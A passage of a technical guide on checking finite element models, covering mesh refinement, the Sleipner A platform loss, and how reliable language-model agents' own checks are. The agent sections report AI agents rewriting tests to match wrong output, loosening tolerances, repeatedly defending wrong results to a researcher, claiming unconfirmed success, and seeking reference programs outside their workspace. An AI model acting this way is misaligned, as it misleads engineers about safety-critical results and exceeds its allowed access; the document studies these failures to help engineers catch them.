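The first three rows are less useful because the single layer is outside the asymptotic range. They give an order of only 1.47 and an extrapolated deflection of 0.967 mm, 1.5 per cent too high. The 10 per cent rule then requires a safety factor of 3, which widens the band to 14 per cent on either side.

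The same formulas give the element size needed for a given accuracy. Reducing the index from 1.1 to 0.5 per cent requires shrinking the elements from 6.25 to about 4.2 mm, which gives 12 layers. In a solid model, halving the element size multiplies the number of elements by eight. Going back to the quadratic bricks of the original file takes much less computation than refining the mesh, because they can represent bending.

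### A narrow band around a wrong answer

This procedure does not check the model against the specification. Suppose the model has the section on its side (F1), so that the beam is only 20 mm deep, and the engineer again uses one, two, four and eight layers of square elements. The estimated deflections are 4.01, 5.31, 5.78 and 5.91 mm. The order is still 1.85 and the index still 1.1 per cent. The results approach 5.95 mm, which is correct for a beam on its side but more than six times the deflection the specification implies. Models with the wrong modulus (F2) or the misread load (F8) converge just as well.

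F3 can be an exception because it puts 1,000 N on each end node, so its total load depends on the mesh. If the mesher rebuilds the node set for each mesh and the load line stays the same, a flat model has two, three, five and nine loaded nodes on the four meshes. The estimated deflections are 1.3, 2.5, 4.6 and 8.5 mm, with no sign of approaching a limit.

Refinement can also create this fault in a correct file. A load of 200 N on each of five nodes gives the correct total of 1,000 N for four layers, but eight layers have nine nodes, so the total becomes 1,800 N. The engineer should check the total reaction on every mesh. Applying the load as a pressure or traction on the end face avoids the problem.

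### When refinement misleads

Elastic theory gives an infinite stress at a sharp internal corner, such as the one in an L-bracket drawn without a fillet. At a 90-degree corner, the computed stress rises by a factor of about 1.37 each time the engineer halves the element size around it, so 100 MPa becomes 137, 188 and 258 MPa on the next three meshes. The first three values give an R of about 1.4 and a negative order, and the extrapolation formula returns a stress of roughly zero. The deflection still converges, but its order falls to about 1.1 under uniform refinement.

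If the real part has a fillet, the engineer should model it and put several elements around the curve. Without a fillet in the model, the corner stress has no meaning, and the engineer should instead use the stress at a fixed distance from the corner or the total force through the section. The engineer should also look at more than one result, because a mesh that is fine enough for one load case may be too coarse for another. Similarly, *SIREN* (2026) computes the wave resistance of ships, and its results converged well at medium speeds but not at the top of the speed range on the finest mesh.

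Stress plots can hide errors by averaging the values from adjacent elements. At the top of the beam in F6, where the first two elements from the wall meet, the first gives about 42 MPa and the second about 38 MPa. Most plotting programs show 40 MPa there, but the correct value is 54 MPa. Switching off the averaging reveals the 4 MPa jump between the elements, which is less than a third of the 14 MPa error in the plotted value. Jumps help the engineer find where the mesh needs smaller elements, but measuring the error requires a second and third mesh.

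Averaging is just as risky when the engineer calculates a force or moment from the stresses. NAFEMS calculated the mid-span bending moment this way for one Sleipner wall, using a model with two elements along each edge, and got a third of the correct value. The error fell below 5 per cent only with 32 elements per edge. The forces at the nodes balance the applied load on any mesh, so they are a better source.

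Reduced integration prevents shear locking but can introduce hourglassing. The solver evaluates the strains only at the element's centre, where κx and κy are both zero, so the element has no resistance to bending and a single layer can fold into a zigzag of hourglass shapes. Solvers add a small artificial stiffness to prevent this. Without that stiffness, the energy estimate for the cantilever gives 1.27, 1.02 and 0.97 mm with two, four and eight layers, so these elements approach the answer from above. Running the model with both full and reduced integration takes little extra effort and brackets the correct deflection, which lies between 0.945 and 0.967 mm with eight layers. The engineer should use at least four layers and confirm that the artificial energy is no more than a few per cent of the strain energy.

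Volumetric locking affects materials such as rubber, which hardly change volume. Linear elements can't bend without changing volume somewhere, and in these materials that takes a great deal of energy, so the elements are too stiff. For a strip that can't widen sideways, a square element is too stiff by a factor of 1.6 at a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, about 13 at 0.49 and about 126 at 0.499. Hybrid elements, which treat the pressure as a separate unknown, avoid this. A quick test is to raise the ratio from 0.49 to 0.499, which makes a real strip about 1 per cent stiffer but makes one layer of locked elements almost ten times as stiff.

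Results from two meshes can also agree by chance, or because the meshes are nearly the same. Going from four to five layers in F6 changes the deflection by only 1.1 per cent, but the remaining error is 1.9 per cent. An engineer who stops when the change falls below 2 per cent would accept this result. Results may also rise and then fall. Seamplex's three values for the LE10 plate, 5.36, 5.41 and 5.38 MPa, give an R of −0.6, so the extrapolation formula doesn't apply. It is then better to report the spread of the results and run a fourth mesh.

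Even three meshes may not be enough. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026) found that at one flow rate the result changed more from the medium to the fine mesh than from the coarse to the medium. It treats the extrapolated value at that flow rate as qualitative only, which is the right response if a finer mesh would take too much computation.

The mesh may not be the main source of numerical error. Suppose a simulation of a wall warming up has mesh errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025 K on three meshes, and the time step adds 2 K to each result. The observed order of convergence is exactly 2 and the estimated error band is tiny, but the temperature is about 2 K wrong. The engineer should halve the time step on one mesh and see how much the result changes. The engineer should also tighten the solver's tolerance, which determines when an iterative solver stops. Tightening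 it tenfold should change the result by much less than a change of mesh does.

### The mesh of the Sleipner A platform

The Sleipner A platform, whose designers could have found the error by hand, is also the best-known case of a poor mesh contributing to a major loss. The wall that failed was part of a tricell, a small triangular space between three of the large round cells. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that, within two months of the sinking, the owner's investigators found that the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements and that the computed shear forces in the failed area were only 53 per cent of the correct values.

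This 47 per cent shortfall is slightly larger than NAFEMS's 45 per cent. Wackers, who had access to the companies' internal reports, gives about 43 per cent in *Resonating Cultures* (2004). All three figures mean the wall carried nearly twice the shear force the designers had calculated.

Wackers describes how the mesh came about. The designers found the tricell walls too long for their thickness and shortened them by filling the sharp corners with concrete. In the model, this meant adding a triangular element at each corner, which reduced the number of elements across the wall from six to four. The remaining elements were skewed, with angles 13 and 26 degrees away from square. After an outside reviewer raised concerns about irregular elements, consultants went through them and changed some, but left those in the tricells. The software handbook allowed angles up to 45 degrees, and an earlier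 platform had similar elements.

Wackers concludes from this that there was "no error" in the design work, because the team broke no rule and every review passed the design. Statoil disagreed, finding that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the results. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that the reviews judged the elements by their angles and by precedent. This is the important fact for checking a model, because neither angles nor precedent shows how much the shear force would change on a finer mesh.

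NAFEMS tested a similar mesh of distorted elements. The shear force calculated from the stresses was 48 per cent too low at the centre of the element and 62 per cent too low compared with the force at the end of the wall. With rectangular elements the same stress gives the correct average, but NAFEMS calls this a coincidence. Refining the mesh did not fully solve the problem. A sharp corner at the end of the wall disturbed the stresses, and on the finest mesh the shear force still varied by 0.47 N depending on which side of the section the stresses came from. The nodal forces gave the correct 2.5 N even on the coarsest mesh.

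Refining the mesh would therefore have shown the engineers that the shear force calculated from stresses hadn't converged, but might not have given them a reliable value. They needed to read the force from the nodes or calculate it by hand.

The mesh was only part of the cause. SINTEF, the research organisation that advised Statoil's investigators, attributed the loss to the finite element error combined with insufficient anchorage of the reinforcement. Statoil also found that the designers had given the joint between the walls the same shear reinforcement as the walls themselves. It concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

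Later calculations supported this explanation. Collins and colleagues modelled the wall as built, including the cracking of the concrete, and predicted failure under 62 m of water, close to the actual 65 m. They also found that the wall could have resisted about 20 m more if the stirrups (steel ties through its thickness) had continued higher up, or if the steel bars across the joint had been half a metre longer. Either change would have prevented the failure, but neither would have let the wall withstand the 105 m needed for a safety factor of 1.5. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) adds that the builder commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the causes.

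*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends that commercial programs automatically warn users about the risk of errors. Such warnings can't replace a refinement study, because a program that warned about skew angles above 45 degrees would not have flagged the tricell elements.

### Convergence studies by language models

No published benchmark seems to test whether a language model can plan a convergence study, carry it out and interpret it correctly. The closest is *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which had language models write Python programs for 24 fluid and heat problems. A program passed if it ran, came close to a reference solution, and had a smaller error when the researchers, rather than the model, refined the mesh and time step.

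The best model passed on about 14 per cent of the problems, although most of the commercial models wrote code that ran in over 60 per cent of cases. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now far behind the best available, so the 14 per cent is a poor guide to current ones. The test was also fairly lenient. It allowed a squared error of up to 10 per cent of the squared solution, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 per cent. It also counted any decrease in the error as convergence, so a program that converged at order 1 where theory predicts order 2 would pass.

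*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* covers much newer language models and lists convergence studies among the ways to assess a computation, but does not score them separately. It compares the models' programs with reference results on fixed inputs, so a language model can succeed without changing the mesh.

Some systems refine the mesh automatically, though not always for the right reason. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system offers four mesh densities and retries with a finer mesh or smaller load steps when the solver fails to converge. A mesh like the one in F6 would never trigger a retry, because the solver converges without trouble. Without extra refinement near the crack, their fracture simulations often predicted that the crack would start at the wrong displacement. In the one fracture case they audited, the elements at the notch were about 0.020 long, compared with a crack width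 of 0.03 in the model. The saved files didn't record the maximum allowed element size, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the mesh met it.

At least one agent has interpreted refinement correctly. Wilke's agent recognised that the peak stress at the L-bracket's screw holes would keep rising without limit as the mesh was refined. This is a single case, though, and the agent was looking for a reason to excuse a result outside its bounds.

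A language model can still do most of the work, since a script that runs one model at four element sizes is routine to write. The engineer should set the quantity, the location, the element sizes and the stopping rule beforehand. A language model told only to refine until the result converges may stop at the first two meshes that happen to agree, or leave out one that doesn't fit. The script should save the element count, total reaction and chosen result for every mesh, so that the engineer can calculate R, p and the index in a spreadsheet in a few minutes.

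## What a language model's own checks are worth

A language model can write the script for a refinement study or a reaction check in a minute, and most agents test their own work without being asked. An engineer who has to approve many finite element models will want to know how much to trust an agent that reports success.

The best evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026). Fifteen language models wrote Python functions for 17 finite element tasks, including plastic deformation, plate bending, rubber-like materials and vibration in three dimensions. Each model tried every task five times. A function counted as correct only if its output matched a reference program's on every test input. When the models had to answer in one go without running any code, their scores ranged from 32.9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1 per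 cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They used either SimpleAgent, a harness that offers only "run Python" and "submit", or OpenHands, which adds files, a web browser and planning tools. Running and testing the code helped, raising the six models' average share of correct programs from 59 per cent without tools to 70 per cent with SimpleAgent and 63 per cent with OpenHands.

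The agents' own testing also leaves many errors. In 1,020 runs the agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of these (27 per cent) were wrong, although the agent had tested every one of them in some way. The error rate was 12 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These agents were writing the solver itself, so the percentages don't carry over to writing input files for an existing one. CalculiX's developers have already tested its elements, so an engineer who uses it has little reason to fear a wrong shape function. The tasks also spelled out the mathematics and the meaning of every input, whereas an ordinary request leaves much more room for misreading. The ways agents came to accept wrong results are more likely to carry over, because they involve how agents choose tests and how they react when one fails.

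### Six ways a self-check fails

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 failed runs into six overlapping categories. The last column of the table gives an equivalent mistake for the reference cantilever.

| Failure | Runs | Example from the study | Equivalent for the cantilever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing too few kinds of case | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the axes, and it failed on a distorted mesh | Checking only static results, which can't reveal F7 |
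| Relying on generic consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid movements as proof | Comparing the reaction with the load in the file, which all eight faults pass |
| Using the same error in program and test | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and calculated the expected stress from the same misreading | Predicting the deflection from the misread load (F8) |
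| Changing the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output | Getting 5.95 mm instead of 0.95 mm (F1), then swapping width and depth in the formula |
| Changing the program after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed, and the accumulated plastic strain became negative | Refining the mesh after the load check, so that a force per node adds up to more (F3) |
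| Setting the tolerance too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so zero would have passed | Accepting 0.95 mm plus or minus 1 mm, which lets F4 and F6 pass |

In 137 runs, the agent both tested too few kinds of case and relied on generic checks. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a wrong stiffness matrix can pass a hundred symmetry checks.

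Errors that appear in both the model's program and its tests are the most worrying kind for input files, because a loosely worded request gives the model more to misread. It isn't clear that better models avoid them. Claude Opus 5 submitted only 19 wrong programs, but in 7 of those runs its tests contained the same error.

These percentages cover only failed runs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested just as narrowly and had no error to find, so the percentages don't show how strongly each habit predicts a wrong result. Three language models labeled each run by reading it alongside the reference program, and they agreed completely on 104 of the 249 runs. GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. Agreement was weakest on loose tolerances and narrow test cases, so the exact percentages are less certain than the fact that the categories exist.

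### One right in three, or three right in three

Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a 96.5 per cent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right (Pass@3) and a 77.1 per cent chance of getting all three right (Pass³).

Pass@3 and Pass³ can differ widely. Suppose a model solves a task in three of five attempts. Any three of those attempts include at least one correct program, so Pass@3 is 100 per cent. Only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of correct programs, so Pass³ is 10 per cent.

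Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts is right, so it matters only to someone who can tell which attempt that is. An engineer with three different input files and no independent check can't. Pass³ requires all three attempts to be right, which is closer to everyday use, where people rely on whatever the agent delivers each time. Tools can improve one measure without improving the other. For example, SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 from 70.6 to 80.6 per cent, but its Pass³ fell slightly, from 38.8 to 38.2 per cent.

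Repeating a run is also a limited check, because failures cluster on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73 of its 85 SimpleAgent runs, and all 12 failures fell on four of the 17 tasks. At least one of three attempts would be right 99.7 per cent of the time if every run had the same independent 86 per cent chance of success, but the clustering suggests that the chance varies by task. Three attempts therefore protect mainly against occasional slips, and much less on problems the model tends to get wrong. The engineer usually doesn't know whether a new part is one of those problems.

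### A separate tester

A model that writes good programs does not necessarily write good tests. Hamdi and colleagues also had the 15 models write tests, which succeeded only if they accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the best programmer, had a success rate of 49.9 per cent. GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna came third with 74.3 per cent, although only 54.1 per cent of its programs were right. In the original *FEM-Bench*, which had easier tasks, the best model also differed, with Gemini 3 Pro best at writing functions and GPT-5 best at writing tests.

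This suggested giving coding and testing to different models. In an exploratory experiment, a coder and a tester both read the task but kept separate conversations. The tester received each program only in compiled form, so it could run the program but not see the source code, and it had to work out the expected results from the task. Its tests carried over from one version to the next. The coder got written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves, which made it harder to write code that merely satisfied them. Only the tester could submit the program.

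The solver that failed the rigid translation test described earlier came from this experiment and was for a rubber-like material. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the program and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Astra first tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of 15 tests. Fable used Astra's comments to correct the tangent, the matrix that describes how the forces change as the body deforms, and failures fell to four. The rigid translation test then exposed the wrong shape-function derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the independent evaluation.

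| Arrangement | Correct programs, of 85 | At least one of three right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one answer, no tools | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra as coder, Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one answer, no tools | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as coder, GPT-6 Astra as tester | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The scores of 97.6 and 88.8 per cent are the highest in the study, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the coder from the tester. The pairs could run code and the single models could not, and the study didn't test either model alone as an agent. With Fable as coder, the pair produced only one more correct program than Fable did unaided. The test-writing scores didn't predict which pair would do better, since Fable was the weaker test writer but was the tester in the better pair, although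 a difference of four programs could be chance.

The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks that depend on the Specht triangle, an uncommon plate element. Across all 15 models, only 4 of 75 unaided attempts produced correct shape functions for this element. A second model helped least on tasks where both models lacked the necessary knowledge.

### When the agent defends the error

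An agent in a conversation can do something worse than miss an error, which is to persuade the engineer that there isn't one. This happened to Chiang and He in the last stage of their furnace model, when they added the growth of graphene on the copper. The covered fraction of the surface, θ, runs from 0 to 1. Methane can deposit only where the copper is still bare, so the deposition rate has to contain a factor that falls to zero as the surface fills:

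```
deposition rate = k·pⁿ·(1 − θ)^α
```

Here k is a rate constant, p is the methane pressure, and n and α are fixed exponents. Claude Opus 4.6 left out the factor with (1 − θ), even though the conversation had repeatedly covered self-limiting growth. The surface filled up while the methane in the gas hardly changed. Claude attributed this to a low Damköhler number (the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed), which means that fresh methane arrives much faster than the surface uses it.

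A later version included the missing factor but inverted the formula for the gas density. The copper became 98.5 per cent covered in half a second, about 200 times too fast. The run converged, θ stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance closed almost to rounding error. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude repeated the Damköhler explanation. When questioned again, it gave a more detailed version, and the third time it framed the explanation differently but reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the errors only by going through the equations and the code by hand.

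The mass balance compares the methane that enters with the methane that leaves or reacts, and it closes even if the reaction rate is wrong. A rough estimate of the time needed to fill the surface would have exposed the density error. The surface can hold 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol per square metre, and the corrected model starts by depositing about 7 × 10⁻⁷ mol per square metre per second, which would fill it in about 90 seconds.

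In GPT's versions of the model, wrong densities caused the opposite error, leaving almost no deposition. GPT's output defended this result with the same argument, that the methane was unchanged because the Damköhler number was low. This explanation fits both no growth and growth 200 times too fast, so it is not evidence for either result.

The study compared two assistants, each with and without four explicit instructions drawn from the literature, such as to include the density in the transport term. The researcher sorted the failures into eight types:

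| Type of failure | Example | Setups affected, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | No copper foil in the model | 2 |
| Missing physics | No (1 − θ) factor | 2 |
| Misuse of a MOOSE object | Passing a density to an object that doesn't accept one | 3 |
| Wrong form of an equation | No density in the flow term | 3 |
| Units and parameters | Molar mass of carbon entered as 12 kg/mol | 2 |
| Numerical stability | Coverage above 1 | 3 |
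| Coupling | Coverage calculated from the inlet methane everywhere | 2 |
| Defence of a wrong result | The Damköhler argument | 3 |

The four instructions cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. But the assistants still defended wrong results in three setups, two of which had the instructions. One person made all the classifications, on one furnace and with models from the first half of 2026, so the table is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often.

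### Reflection and second opinions

A general instruction to be careful seems to add little. Shi and Zhang's instruction to reflect did not change the FoamBench score, but only four of the 110 problems remained unsolved without it, so the test could not have shown a large benefit.

Asking a model to find fault with its own answers can also lead it to reject correct ones. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers found more errors than any other reviewer, but they also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family found fewer errors but made only 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, and it was the only reviewer to improve accuracy significantly.

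The material a reviewer is given can matter more than which model does the review. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted defects in 47 software design documents and had fresh sessions of Claude Opus review them. Some defects contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the earlier drafting conversation between a developer and a language model. For example, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes. Reviewers with the conversation caught 416 of 423 such defects, while reviewers with only the document caught one. The second result was expected, because Farrag deliberately chose defects that the document alone could not reveal. F8 is this kind of defect.

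Reviewers caught about as many of the defects visible in the document with the conversation (87.5 per cent) as without it (88.4 per cent). A procedure with five review stages took five times as long as a single fresh review and found slightly fewer of the planted defects.

It is less clear whether the reviewer should be a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and talks that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding them than a fresh session of Claude. One review by each model found 85 errors and two reviews by Claude found 64, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors. A second review in the original conversation was significantly worse than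 one fresh review. These numbers are only a rough guide, because some of the records are of uncertain quality and an unaudited program matched the findings to the planted errors.

Several models that agree provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth n_eff independent ones:

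```
n_eff     = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)
```

Ten smaller judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that its panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, and that the best single judge did better than the panel.

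In the second formula, m is the chance that one reviewer misses a setup fault. If m is 20 per cent, two independent reviewers would both miss the fault in 4 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss it in 13 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for input files. It is probably highest for ambiguous requests, where all the models may fill a gap with the same usual assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model tends to accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and that models from the judge's own provider benefit most.

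Language models are still useful reviewers. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the easier tasks. But 17.1 per cent of the mechanics models written by leading open-weight language models ran and contained errors that were hard to detect. The study suggests comparing independently generated simulation models, possibly built with different simulation programs. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because if two files give 0.95 mm and 5.95 mm for the same cantilever, at least one is wrong, even if the same language model wrote both.

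### Dividing the work

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the most independent checks are those the generating model can't write, such as an executable test or a measurement. It cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when an outside check confirmed none. For a finite element input file, this means the engineer supplies the expected values and can leave much of the remaining work to a language model.

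| Job for the language model | What it needs | What to withhold | What the engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with the specification | Specification and input file | The writing model's summary and explanations | The specification, written from the drawing |
| Write a checking script | Specification, names of node sets and output files | The results of the run | Expected values and tolerances |
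| Build a second model | Specification | The first input file | The quantities to compare |
| Repair a fault | Input file and the failed item | Permission to edit anything else | The correct value and its source |

For the cantilever, the values that come from outside the agent's work are the specified load, the hand predictions of deflection, stress and frequency, and the mass in tonnes. They should be kept in a file that the agent can read but not change, so that it can't adjust a test to fit the result. If the engineer also wants a language model's prediction as a second opinion, it should come from a session with no access to the input file or these values.

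The wording of a request can also make a defence less likely. "Is this model correct?" asks for a verdict, and "Why is the deflection 5.95 mm?" asks for an explanation, which a language model can nearly always produce. A request for facts that the engineer can look up is safer, preferably in a fresh session:

```
For each item in specification.txt, quote the line of
cantilever.inp that sets it and give the value and unit.
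Mark the item satisfied, violated or unresolved.
List every value in the input file that the
specification does not contain.
Do not explain differences and do not edit the file.
```

For F1, the answer should list a width of 50 mm where the specification gives 20 mm. This format also limits the harm from an overcritical reviewer, because the engineer can check an objection by reading the quoted line.

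When a result falls outside its interval, the engineer should ask for a test and decide beforehand what outcome would count as a failure. In Chiang and He's run with the surface reaction switched off, for example, the transport equation is wrong if the methane changes by more than 0.01 per cent between inlet and outlet, whatever explanation the agent offers. They also require an audit of the equations before the result is accepted if the surface fills more than ten times faster than the hand estimate.

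A checking script needs its own test, and the benchmark's rule for tests applies here too. The engineer runs the script on a correct file for a simple part and on copies with known faults. A script that compares the reaction with the load in the file would fail this test because it accepts all eight faulty cantilevers. The correct file is needed because a script that rejects everything would also catch every fault.

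Language models need the tightest limits when they make repairs. In the MOOSE repair experiment, models introduced new errors by following a list of differences from a misread specification. Taverniers and colleagues restrict their agent to small edits on a copy of the file. Ordinary code then checks that the parts that worked before remain, and discards the copy if they don't. The agent may not repeat a failed edit, and a person takes over after a fixed number of attempts. An engineer without such a system can compare the old and new files with a text-comparison program and rerun the checks on the new one. The engineer can also save a checksum of the input file (a short code that changes whenever the file does) with every set of results, and use it later to check whether the file in use is the one that passed.

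## Choosing the checks and deciding whether to accept the model

Engineers rarely have time to run every check on every model, so they need to know which faults each check finds. The table shows this for the reference cantilever. It assumes that all expected values come from the specification, that the hand predictions have a tolerance of about 3 per cent, and that the engineer reads the stress 100 mm from the wall. The known case is the pull along the beam with a Poisson's ratio of zero.

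| Fault | Input comparison | Hand deflection | Hand stress | Force sum | Moment sum | Mass | Known case | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, section on its side | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| F2, modulus of aluminium | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| F3, full load on each node | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Detected | Depends |
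| F4, load spread along the beam | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| F5, sideways load | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| F6, linear elements | Depends | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| F7, density 1,000 times too high | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends | Missed | Missed |
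| F8, misread load | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Depends | Missed |

Refining the mesh reveals F3 only if the force on each node stays the same as the number of loaded nodes grows. Comparing the input with the specification reveals F6 if the specification names the element type, and checking the mass reveals F7 if the engineer has written the expected value in tonnes. Whether the checks reveal F8 depends on where the load in the specification came from.

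### The smallest set

Two checks are enough to find F1 to F7. The input comparison finds all of them except F6, and it can be paired with the hand deflection, the hand stress or refinement, any of which finds F6. The hand deflection and the mass check together also find all seven. The best pair is the input comparison and the hand deflection, because each finds F1 to F5 on its own. If the engineer overlooks a wrong digit in the file, the model's deflection will still disagree with the hand calculation.

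With this pair, F6 and F7 are each found by only one check. Adding the mass and refinement checks makes four, and each of the seven faults is then found by at least two of them. These four are a sensible minimum for a single part.

The known case adds nothing for faults F1 to F7, but it reveals some faults that aren't in the table. If only the last 50 mm of the beam has the modulus of aluminium, the model still passes every check against the hand predictions, but under a pull the beam stretches 20 per cent more than it should. The same pull also reveals an extra support that stops the tip from moving along the beam.

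### The misread load

The F8 model passes every check if the engineer takes the load from the language model's summary.

| Quantity | Expected for 1,000 N | Expected for 10,000 N | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection (mm) | 0.96 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| Stress 100 mm from the wall (MPa) | 48 | 480 | 48 |
| Force at the wall (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Moment at the wall (N·mm) | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
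| Lengthening under a pull (mm) | 0.00238 | 0.0238 | 0.00238 |

Taverniers and colleagues met the same problem in their carbon dioxide simulations. The request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The generated files specified 5 or 10 kg per second and continued the injection past the stopping date. The mass balance check still passed because the stored mass matched the injected mass. Comparing the stored mass with the requested rate multiplied by the requested time, about 252 million kg, would have exposed the error.

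The only way to find a misread load is to compare it with the original requirement, so the second person who checks the specification should read the load, its direction and its unit from the drawing before seeing the specification. This comparison is worth repeating just before acceptance, in case somebody has revised the drawing.

### Why passed checks don't multiply

Each passed check has a likelihood ratio, and the ratios can be multiplied together only if the checks miss faults independently of one another. The next table is based on the correct specified load and on the assumptions that the eight faults are equally common and that a correct model always passes.

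| Checks passed | Faults that pass them all | Actual ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | F7 | 8 | 8 |
| Deflection and stress | F7 | 8 | 32 |
| Deflection, stress and force sum | F7 | 8 | 51 |
| Deflection, stress, force sum and moment sum | F7 | 8 | 102 |

If half of all generated models are right, a ratio of 102 would give this one a 99 per cent probability of being right. The actual probability is 89 per cent, the same as after the deflection check alone, because the other three checks detect only faults that the deflection check has already detected.

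The mass check is the weakest in the first table when used alone, because it finds only one of the eight faults, F7. It is the most useful check to add after the deflection check, which finds every fault except F7. Together the two checks find all eight faults, although the model could still have a fault that isn't on the list.

If all four expected values rest on the misread load, F8 passes too, and the probability falls to 80 per cent. More checks based on the same load would not raise it. If 5 per cent of specifications contain a wrong load, about 5 per cent of the accepted models will be wrong, even if the checks find every other kind of fault.

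Software can also introduce an error that the model and the check share. CROSS (2026), a safety reporting scheme for structures, describes a structural analysis program that had the wrong properties for a steel section. A hand calculation using those properties would agree with the faulty model. CROSS concludes that engineers need varied forms of quality assurance.

### Testing the procedure with planted faults

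Planted faults can test a whole checking procedure as well as a single script. The engineer starts with a model known to be correct, preferably of a real part, and makes perhaps 20 copies with one fault each and five correct copies. A colleague or a checking script then checks all 25, with nothing in the files to show which are faulty. The engineer counts both the faults found and the correct files rejected.

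The planted faults should resemble those that language models make. In MooseBench, most were wrong coefficients and boundary conditions. Each fault must also matter to the specification, because nobody should lose marks for missing a change that has no effect.

A checking procedure can find every fault in a small test and still have a high miss rate. If it finds all eight planted faults, its true miss rate could be as high as 31 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Finding 20 out of 20 lowers the limit to 14 per cent, and it takes 59 out of 59 to reach 5 per cent. These limits apply only to faults of the kind planted.

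*GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, planted faults in correct programs. Its developers had also used these faults to find and repair weak tests, so they treat the detection rate as an upper bound for new faults. An engineer can avoid this problem by using half of the faults to improve the procedure and the other half to measure it. The developers also point out that planted faults may not resemble the errors that agents make.

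Checks are better tested by planting faults in the input file than by passing wrong values straight to the checks. Taverniers and colleagues gave their checking functions 15 wrong values directly, and the functions caught them all and raised no false alarms on the correct values. They also planted seven defects in input files and switched off the input checks. The remaining checks missed a negative rock density and a sealing layer with the permeability of the storage zone. The density check that ran after the simulation had been reading the fluid's density instead of the rock's.

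If an agent does the checking, it must not have access to the list of planted faults. In preliminary runs for *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated the agents in a container.

### Order of work and stopping rules

The order below puts quick checks first, except that the specification and predictions must come before any results. The times are rough estimates for a part as simple as the cantilever.

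| Step | Work | Time | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the specification; a second person reads the loads from the drawing | 30 minutes | Nobody has decided an item that affects a wanted result |
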